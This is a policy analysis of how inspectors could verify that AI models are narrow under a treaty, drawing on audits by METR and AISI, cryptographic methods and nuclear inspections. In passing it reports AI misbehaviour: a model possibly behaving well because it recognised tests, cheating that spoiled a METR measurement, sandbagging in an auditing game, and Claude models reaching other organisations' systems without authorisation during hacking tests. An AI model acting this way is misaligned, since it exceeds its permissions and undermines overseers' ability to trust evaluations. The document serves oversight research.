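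For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal risk report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them does not show how much METR's extra access contributed.

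Preparing records for outsiders can also expose mistakes by the host. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and in July it described three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An honest host can therefore give inspectors incomplete records without knowing it, so inspectors have reason to check for themselves that training records are complete.

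### Who controls the findings

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this approval step was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did neither.

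The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the final text. They could still redact their own information, and could leave without public notice at any time before approving its release. METR says its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access.

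METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

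Letting hosts withdraw from testing without disclosure would undermine a narrowness certificate more than redactions would. A host could end a test that was going badly, change the model and apply again, and nobody would know about the first attempt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A certifier could also publish every application, including withdrawn ones. Redacted evidence can still support a certificate if the people relying on the certificate trust the certifier, though states that distrust each other may demand to see more.

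The table summarises the main tests. AISI and CAISI, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute, carried out the two earliest together.

| Testers | What they tested | Access and information | Extent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, late 2024 | Queries before release | One joint test of each | No known access to internals |
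| Apollo Research and AISI | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Queries before release | Less than a week | Apollo Research raised the possibility that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Queries, raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire | A set of software tasks | Cheating spoiled the main measurement |
| METR | Internal models at four companies, early 2026 | Queries, raw reasoning, information on internal use and monitoring | One month | Companies could leave silently |
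| METR | The pace of AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Internal data, a private risk report, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Models with cyber safeguards disabled | 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra | Results do not describe the models as the public uses them |

Nobody can use these tests to calculate how often testers miss an ability. In the auditing game, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so they could count the testers' mistakes. Nobody has that knowledge about a commercial model, so when testers find nothing, the ability may be absent or they may have missed it. A later test that uses more resources sometimes provides a hint. AISI found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computation changed the abilities it measured, which suggests that earlier tests with lower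 limits had understated some models' abilities.

### What the law lets testers demand

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this access can follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The code does not say which techniques each of these includes, so a company could argue that queries alone were appropriate, which would leave the retraining claim untested. Charnock and colleagues try to specify the techniques with their levels AL1 to AL3.

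Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators should have enough staff. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, about a quarter of that time. With one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues expect testers to find obvious problems using existing tools, but not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A certifier would often need new tests, because few existing ones suit a model that takes only amino acid sequences as input.

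Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows deeper access. The European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through interfaces or further technical means, including source code, and has been able to use its enforcement powers over such models since August 2026. "Further technical means" could include fine-tuning or reading activations, although the article names neither. But the power covers only general-purpose models, so a company that calls its model narrow could argue that Article 92 does not apply. The Commission would then have to determine whether the model is general-purpose without the access that would help most.

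In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Counted in working days, that maximum is close to the European minimum. More time would let testers run more queries and try more prompts, but they still could not fine-tune a model unless the host allowed it.

### Levels of assurance

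Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The audits they describe cover the whole company as well as its models. In January 2026, they judged that the best existing practice had reached the first level.

| Level | Length | Access to models and training | What the audit could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
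| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, reasoning, output probabilities, filters on or off | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Grey-box access, part of the training data, samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, training data, cryptographic evidence of how training took place | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply | Possibly early 2027 |
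| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, weights and data open to inspection, short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resemble AAL-2 in their length, interviews and use of internal documents. But AAL-2 also calls for grey-box access and a check that the audited models are the ones in use, and METR's published work doesn't establish that it had either.

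The first two levels are too weak for a narrowness certificate under a moratorium. Auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word, and those at AAL-2 assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. Both assumptions are reasonable when a company volunteers for a safety review, but much less so when it can legally train a large model only by having it certified as narrow.

AAL-3 would catch most concealment and, with good records of computer use, any major undisclosed training run. But a host might be able to broaden a certified model with a small run. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect relatively small hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues imagine using it to conclude, among other things, that a company has complied with agreed limits on fine-tuning, which is the closest any level comes to the retraining claim. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need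 it to verify an agreement, but in January 2026 they considered it infeasible.

Cost could also be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. An audit could therefore cost as much as training a narrow model at the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP cap. But these estimates are for auditing companies with many general models, and certifying one specialised model should cost less.

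Brundage and colleagues add to the disagreement over how to classify fine-tuning by listing it as outside-the-box access, alongside training data and documents. A treaty would do better to list the operations inspectors may perform than to promise them a level of access.

### Classifying models without testing them

None of the 15 evaluations on METR's list tested whether a model was narrow. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, but the index of its publications lists no test of narrowness. Its closest work is a study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, who assumed that the models were specialised.

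The EU distinguishes general-purpose models from others largely by how a model was built and what it produces. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that meets this test can still fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

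Developers can apply these criteria without an outside tester. A model that outputs only protein structures would normally fall outside them because of its output format alone, whatever somebody could later train it to do. The criteria therefore address the as-delivered claim but hardly cover the other two. Brundage and colleagues similarly exclude Waymo's self-driving cars from their definition of frontier AI because the cars are highly capable in their domain but not general-purpose.

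Sorting models by description takes little time or money, and it may be good enough for the AI Act, where a developer that wrongly calls its model narrow avoids only some documentation and safety duties. Under a moratorium, the same mistake would let the developer train a model the treaty bans.

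## What deeper access can leak and how trials have limited it

A certifier who won't rely on a developer's own description has to test the model, and more thorough testing puts more of the host's secrets at risk. A company worries that a competitor will copy its model or methods, and a state may worry that a rival will learn what its model can do. Researchers have demonstrated some of these leaks on commercial models, and engineers have built tools that let outsiders test a model without seeing its secrets. But the first trial with real secrets on both sides didn't take place until 2026, and its testers could only ask questions.

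### What testers could carry away

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used a paying customer's access to recover the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The layer revealed each model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token, which often correlates with the model's total size. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths.

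The researchers had OpenAI's permission, did not extract GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer, and deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on optional settings that reveal or adjust word probabilities, which count as grey-box access even though the companies sold them to anyone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the recovery and infers a property of the layer beneath, but this is still far from producing a working copy of the model.

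Earlier researchers had copied very small networks almost exactly, some using gradients and others only queries. Those methods fail on large language models, partly because the input is text rather than numbers. But some narrow models do take numbers as input. A network that predicts the outcome of a stroke from 25 numbers resembles those small networks much more than a chatbot does, so a small medical model like this may leak more through black-box access than a far more valuable general model.

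A competitor with only black-box access can also copy what a model does, without learning anything about its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

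People disagree about how much distillation has helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Testers add little to the risk of distillation when a model is already on sale, because a few thousand test questions reveal less than millions of customers' questions. They add more when the host has kept the model to itself. A narrow model may also be easier to distil than a general one, because the copy has to match it on only one kind of task.

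Testers who can copy a model's weights can take the whole model with them, and narrow models are often small enough to fit on a memory stick. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained has 3 billion weights, which take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Testers who can fine-tune a model or examine its filters may also learn how to get round its safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues point out that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

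Training records show how a developer chose, filtered and generated its data. A competitor could use that knowledge to build its next model, whereas stolen weights would give it only the developer's current model. Testers can also take this knowledge away without copying any files, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those who work for several companies could pass on know-how unintentionally.

Nobody knows how often testers with deep access leak secrets, because so few have had it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside tester who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to keep test questions secret. They say the testers who do get weights tend to be the developer's employees or people with similarly close ties to it.

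### Commercial secrets and state secrets

A company's secrets are mostly about how it made its model. They lose value as competitors catch up, and the company can make testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and sue them if they break it. A state's secrets may be about what its model can do or what it has found out, and no court will punish a rival's inspector for passing them to their own government.

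Which kind of access is most dangerous depends on who owns the model. A company usually risks least by giving black-box access, because it already sells the model's answers. A state may need to keep even a single answer secret. If a navy has a model that recognises submarines from sound recordings, inspectors who could send it recordings would soon learn which submarines it misses, even without seeing its weights.

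| Access | What a company could lose | What a state could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's abilities, through distillation | Knowledge of what the model can do and where it fails; any secret in its answers |
| Grey-box | Also the model's width and perhaps its final layer | The same, measured more precisely |
| White-box | Also the architecture, and the weights if testers can copy them | A working copy in which a rival can search for weaknesses |
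| Training-record | Data sources, filters and training methods | Classified data, and evidence of how the state collected it |

Some narrow models are highly secret, while others are mostly open. Developers have published the weights of many scientific models, such as Evo 2, so the only secrets left to negotiate over are in the training records.

A model that only broke codes would be just as narrow, and its owner might guard it more closely than any chatbot. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always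 existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they were also restricting access to the research.

Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had made the same kind of work public. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, including one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that is in use, although the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The sensitivity of the findings seems to explain why the earlier work was public and the December work was not, since both came from the same sort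 of testing.

The companies didn't describe the December models as specialised, so the episode shows how sensitive a model's answers can be, but not how a state would treat a narrow model. But a good code-breaking model would routinely produce answers that sensitive. Letting a rival's inspectors ask it a few questions could do more harm than giving them the weights of a protein model.

A certifier looking for undeclared abilities doesn't need to see the declared one, so the host of a code-breaking model could block code-breaking questions and let testers ask about everything else. But the testers couldn't fully test the filter that blocks those questions, and the host could also use it to hide general abilities.

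### Interfaces and inspection rooms

The simplest way to protect weights is de facto white-box access, in which the weights stay on the host's servers and testers work through an interface. Charnock and colleagues recommend it but don't report a trial of the full set of white-box tools. The closest commercial equivalent is the fine-tuning that companies sell for some models, such as GPT-4o.

The host can limit leaks by capping how much data leaves the server. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so testers limited to 100 megabytes in total can take at most about 0.7% of it, whatever queries they run. The cap gives less protection against distillation, because 100 megabytes of text is roughly 17 million words. It gives almost no protection to short secrets, such as a model's width, which is a single number, or a flaw in a cipher, which might be described on one page.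 Data caps therefore protect commercial weights better than state secrets.

Testers who use an interface have to trust the host's server. A dishonest host could return another model's gradients, or stop a fine-tuning run early and report that the model failed to learn. The host can also read every question and training example the testers send, so if they reuse the same off-list tasks next year, the host may have trained the model to fail them.

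Inspectors can instead work in a room on the host's premises. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries routinely use: staff screening, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files each inspector needs, a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices, and logs of everything inspectors open or run. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a partial precedent for AI, although METR mainly studied company records.

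One server might be enough to test a small model in such a room, since O'Brien and colleagues needed only two chips for their fine-tuning attacks. The main cost is probably staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people experienced in running these safeguards.

The host has to accept that inspectors will remember some of what they see, and the inspectors have to make sure that the computer in the room holds the real model. The log protects the host by recording exactly how the inspectors test, but the inspectors may want to keep their methods private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace more elegant technical methods, most of which need years of further development.

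### Secure enclaves

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the host's and the testers' secrets need protection, and that existing methods protect the testers' poorly. A state might not want to show a rival its questions about weapons, for example, and any certifier would want to keep good test questions secret so that it can reuse them.

A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a processor that encrypts the data in its memory so that whoever runs the computer cannot read it. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of the software it loaded and signs the hash with this key. In a check called attestation, each party verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the software it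 expected.

If everything matches, the host sends its weights over an encrypted connection and the testers send their questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which erases everything else. Either party may hide parts of its code from the other, as long as the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The parties must limit the results just as carefully, because a program that could output anything could output the weights.

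OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the trial used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, but only 71 seconds of that was spent moving the data and computing. The testers could see the model's whole architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the trial didn't achieve its central aim, because neither side had a real secret at stake.

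The 2026 trials involved real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with unpublished weights. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Neither test revealed the weights to the testers or the questions to Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the arrangement to an exam that students cannot see in advance.

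Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a general figure from the chip maker Nvidia. They think legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They used a single Nvidia H100 chip, and larger models would need clusters of enclaves, which they have not yet built. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* has since announced a joint research agreement on such methods between OpenMined and the US government's testing centre.

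The trials still required considerable trust in Google. Enclaves are meant to be safe unless the company that runs the computer colludes with the company that made the chip. In 2024 the computer belonged to Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions. In 2026 Google owned the model, ran the computers, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with open functions would have taken too much engineering, so the testers could not inspect all of it or restrict it to an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a certifier under a moratorium probably shouldn't, because hidden code could in principle produce the answers with something other than the declared weights.

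Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off, so a certifier would want to launch it itself to avoid giving the host another way to withdraw quietly.

Enclaves are less secure when the host controls the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expresses doubt that they would keep data confidential against every attack a state could mount.

### Zero-knowledge audits

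With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can show that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. The host publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then computes an answer and a proof that the answer came from those weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that a committed model produced a certain output from a certain input, and proofs that a declared training procedure produced certain weights from a committed dataset.

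The second kind would be extremely useful for certifying narrowness. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built a system in which the host commits to its data and proves that training on that data, starting from random weights or a public model, produced the final weights. Anyone can then request a calculation on the hidden data or weights, and the host returns the result with a proof. Inspectors could ask how many training examples contain English text and learn only the number. They would also know that the host hadn't secretly started from a general model.

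The audits cost as little as $10 for a simple film recommender and $108 for an image classifier, both very small models. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Even at the fastest rate, a million such steps would take a year and a half on one machine.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against manipulated data. A host could, for instance, disguise general text so that the agreed calculation doesn't detect it, and the proof would still be valid even though the conclusion was wrong.

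Proofs take so much computation because the prover has to express every operation as a set of equations, called constraints. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports that a single pass through GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, produces more than a billion constraints if the prover treats it as one problem. Wang makes this manageable by proving each layer separately, but the method doesn't cover training.

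Newer work on larger models mostly avoids proving how the model was trained. *zkLLMPoT: Efficient Zero Knowledge Proof of Training* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, despite the paper's title, proves only how a finished model performs on a fixed set of texts. The host commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adjust the weights to suit them. The host then proves the model's score on those texts. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Auditors could check a proof in under half a second.

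These times cover the main operations separately, so a complete proof might take longer, but 1,000 proofs at 131 seconds each would take about 36 hours, which would be practical for a certifier. They would provide no more evidence than any other 1,000 black-box tests, and a model with a secret phrase would still pass. The host also sees the texts after the auditor chooses them, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

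Some faster methods keep less of the model secret. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but each proof, of about 3.4 megabytes, includes some of the model's activations and weights. One proof discloses a tiny fraction of a model that size, but a thousand could disclose about a tenth of it, unless they kept revealing the same parts.

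### Tying the tested model to the one in use

None of these tests is worth much if the host can then run a different model. Testers can guard against this with a cryptographic fingerprint:

fingerprint = hash(weights, secret random number)

The fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights and a random number. Any change to the weights alters the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that match it or work out the weights from it. Without the random number, anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could hash it to confirm that it was the real model.

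The testers put the fingerprint of the model they examined on the certificate. Later, the computer serving the model to users uses the same random number to calculate the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and inspectors compare the two. This is much stricter than comparing answers through an interface, which can miss a change that affects only rare questions.

The comparison works only if inspectors can trust the computer that makes it. A dishonest host could load one model and report the fingerprint of another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses this with enclaves, which use a secure chip to sign measurements of the software loaded into them. If the enclave that serves users signs the same fingerprint as the enclave that ran the test, the identity condition holds, provided the enclaves can be trusted.

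The fingerprint should cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (its standing instructions). A narrowness certificate would also have to list any filters and any other models the system can call. Otherwise the host could leave the certified weights unchanged and connect them to a chatbot.

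Harmless changes also alter the fingerprint. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded model no longer matches its certificate. Liang and colleagues face this problem because their proofs apply to a rounded copy of the weights. To connect such a proof to the model in use, the host would have to serve the rounded copy or prove that it came from the original.

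Where users' requests don't run in an enclave, inspectors could repeat a sample of the host's computations. They would record a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving the data centre, choose some outputs at random, and ask the host for the inputs and model that produced them. They would then repeat the work on a separate computer. If the results differ by more than the small variations that chips normally produce, the host may have used a different model.

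*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot of such a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps that copy the traffic. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when a method fails, which should make them more informative than a company's own demonstration. The paper gives no results from either project.

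The developers hope to verify, among other things, that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, which is the identity condition, and that it is only running models, not training them. Inspectors would learn whether each claim was true without seeing the weights, the training data or customers' data. Verifying the second claim would stop a host from retraining a certified model in the monitored data centre, but the host could still retrain it elsewhere, and many of the retraining experiments needed only a couple of chips.

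Both sides have to trust the computer that repeats the work, because the host's weights go into it. Inspectors also have to know that no traffic bypasses the taps. Nobody has published the cost of a working system. Estimates from experts who advised the UN Scientific Advisory Board on verification built into hardware ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to impossible.

### Which methods allow fine-tuning

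Most of these tools confirm the result of a computation that the parties agreed on in advance. In the experiments, fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities more reliably than any other method, and it requires testers to create a new model and see what it can do.

| Method | Most advanced trial | Reported cost | What the parties must still trust | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Commercial fine-tuning services; no trial of full white-box tools | None for testing | That the host's server runs the declared model and reports honestly | Yes |
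| Inspection room | Routine in other industries; METR's review of records at Anthropic | Mostly staff time | That inspectors keep secrets and the computer holds the real model | Yes, with enough chips |
| Secure enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one chip | Under 5% extra computing, plus legal agreements and code review | The chip maker and, in that trial, Google | Possible in principle, but untried |
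| Zero-knowledge audit | Main operations of a model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds a proof | That the agreed calculation measures the right thing | Impractical for large models |
| Recomputation | Pilots on H100 and H200 chips, without results so far | None published | The computer that repeats the work, and the record of traffic | No, but could detect retraining by the host |

Zero-knowledge proofs are the least suitable option. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network. At that rate, a 16-step attack like those Che and colleagues used would take four hours to prove, and the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues ran would take 104 days. Proofs for a language model would take far longer. The host would also have to do the training itself and could see the training data.

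An enclave could run fine-tuning code as well as test questions if both sides approved it. The testers' training data would stay secret, and only the final scores would come out. The main limit is memory. By a common rule of thumb, ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two bytes to run the model. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, like the one in the 2026 trials, could therefore train a model with at most about 5 billion weights. That rules out ordinary fine-tuning of the largest chatbots, but many protein models would fit, including the largest one that Maiwald and colleagues tested. Techniques that adjust only some of the weights would allow larger models.

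Testers can already fine-tune a model through an interface or in an inspection room, but the host is left with whatever they create. If they use the host's server to retrain a protein model to program competently, they have disproved the retraining claim but may have given the host the general model that the moratorium forbids. They would then have to watch the host delete it and hope that no copy remained. In an enclave, the retrained model would exist only in encrypted memory and would disappear when the enclave shut down.

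## How rivals have inspected each other's weapons

A rival government has to agree to let inspectors use an enclave or an inspection room, however well it protects secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained for decades over similar access to nuclear weapons. They failed to agree in 1963, but by 1988 American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory. The agreements that worked let inspectors answer one narrow question while the host hid almost everything else.

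### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and Britain wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so the two governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

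The American figures came from a rule of thumb. Dean (1963) recalled in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that, as US negotiator, he had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. That meant 12 inspections a year if there were 60 such tremors annually, as Soviet scientists said, and 20 if there were 100. Dean later suggested eight to ten, citing better instruments. By April 1963 the West was asking for seven, as President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

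The difference between three and seven inspections mattered, though neither number would have made detection close to certain. Suppose a state hid five tests among 60 tremors and inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 23% chance of reaching at least one test site with three visits and a 47% chance with seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a state could try to make its tests look ordinary.

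Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. They would need only to confirm that they had reached the right place and to move freely within a limited area. Khrushchev replied that he considered inspections unnecessary and had offered two or three only to get an agreement. The Soviet Union wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, but the West wouldn't agree to a number without knowing what inspectors could do.

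In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. MIRI's draft treaty could run into the same dispute over procedures, since it leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

### Watching a test and a factory gate

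A similar problem later held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States didn't ratify it for 16 years, largely because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test on site in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September.

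The Americans preferred to measure an explosion's power with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Instruments that close could also have picked up signals that revealed how the bomb worked, so the two sides agreed on equipment to block those signals, and the host never had to show the design. In 1990 the governments added on-site measurement to the treaty, which came into force that December.

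This was close to a black-box test, because the visitors measured what the bomb did without seeing inside it. It worked because they needed only one number, and because the two sides gave each other the same access, in tests a few weeks apart.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles and allowed much closer inspection. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. They could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister and, up to eight times a year, have a canister opened. They could not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a plant in Utah.

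Under the INF Treaty and then START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk for 21 years. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* cites the arrangement as evidence that a treaty can survive without trust. But watching one gate could not show what was built elsewhere, and the missile that the United States later accused Russia of building in violation of the INF Treaty was a cruise missile from a different company. US intelligence detected it, Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

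START also covered telemetry, the radio signals that missiles transmit during test flights. These signals report measurements such as acceleration, from which a rival can estimate how much weight a missile can carry. Each side had encrypted some of its signals. START banned this for most purposes and required the parties to exchange recordings after test flights, along with the information needed to interpret them. Its successor, New START, limited the exchange to five flights a year and let the country conducting the tests choose which ones.

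When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover each one, so the inspectors could see how many objects there were but not their exact shape. If the host said that an object was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could check the claim with a neutron detector. This is one of the few weapons inspections meant to show that something was absent, as a narrowness certificate is.

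New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. Both reasons are unrelated to how well the inspections worked.

### Managed access

A missile is easy to recognise from outside, but a chemical plant that makes pesticides may look much like one that makes nerve gas. Inspectors who go inside may learn valuable trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore provides for managed access, which lets a host shield its secrets as long as inspectors can still determine whether the plant is making chemical weapons.

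Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which the inspectors choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

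The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking samples for substances on the convention's lists. The inspectors' instrument compares each sample with a library of those substances and displays only the matches, so the inspectors don't learn a company's secret ingredients. But the lists didn't include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. An instrument restricted to the lists would not have reported that agent. A program that scans secret training data for English text could have the same weakness, because it would find only the kinds of general data its developers had thought to look for.

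No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules for them remain mostly untested. This is perhaps because accusing another state is politically risky, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. States have often accepted routine inspections of declared sites, which require no accusation. MIRI's treaty would make inspection a routine condition of an exemption, which could avoid the need for an accusation.

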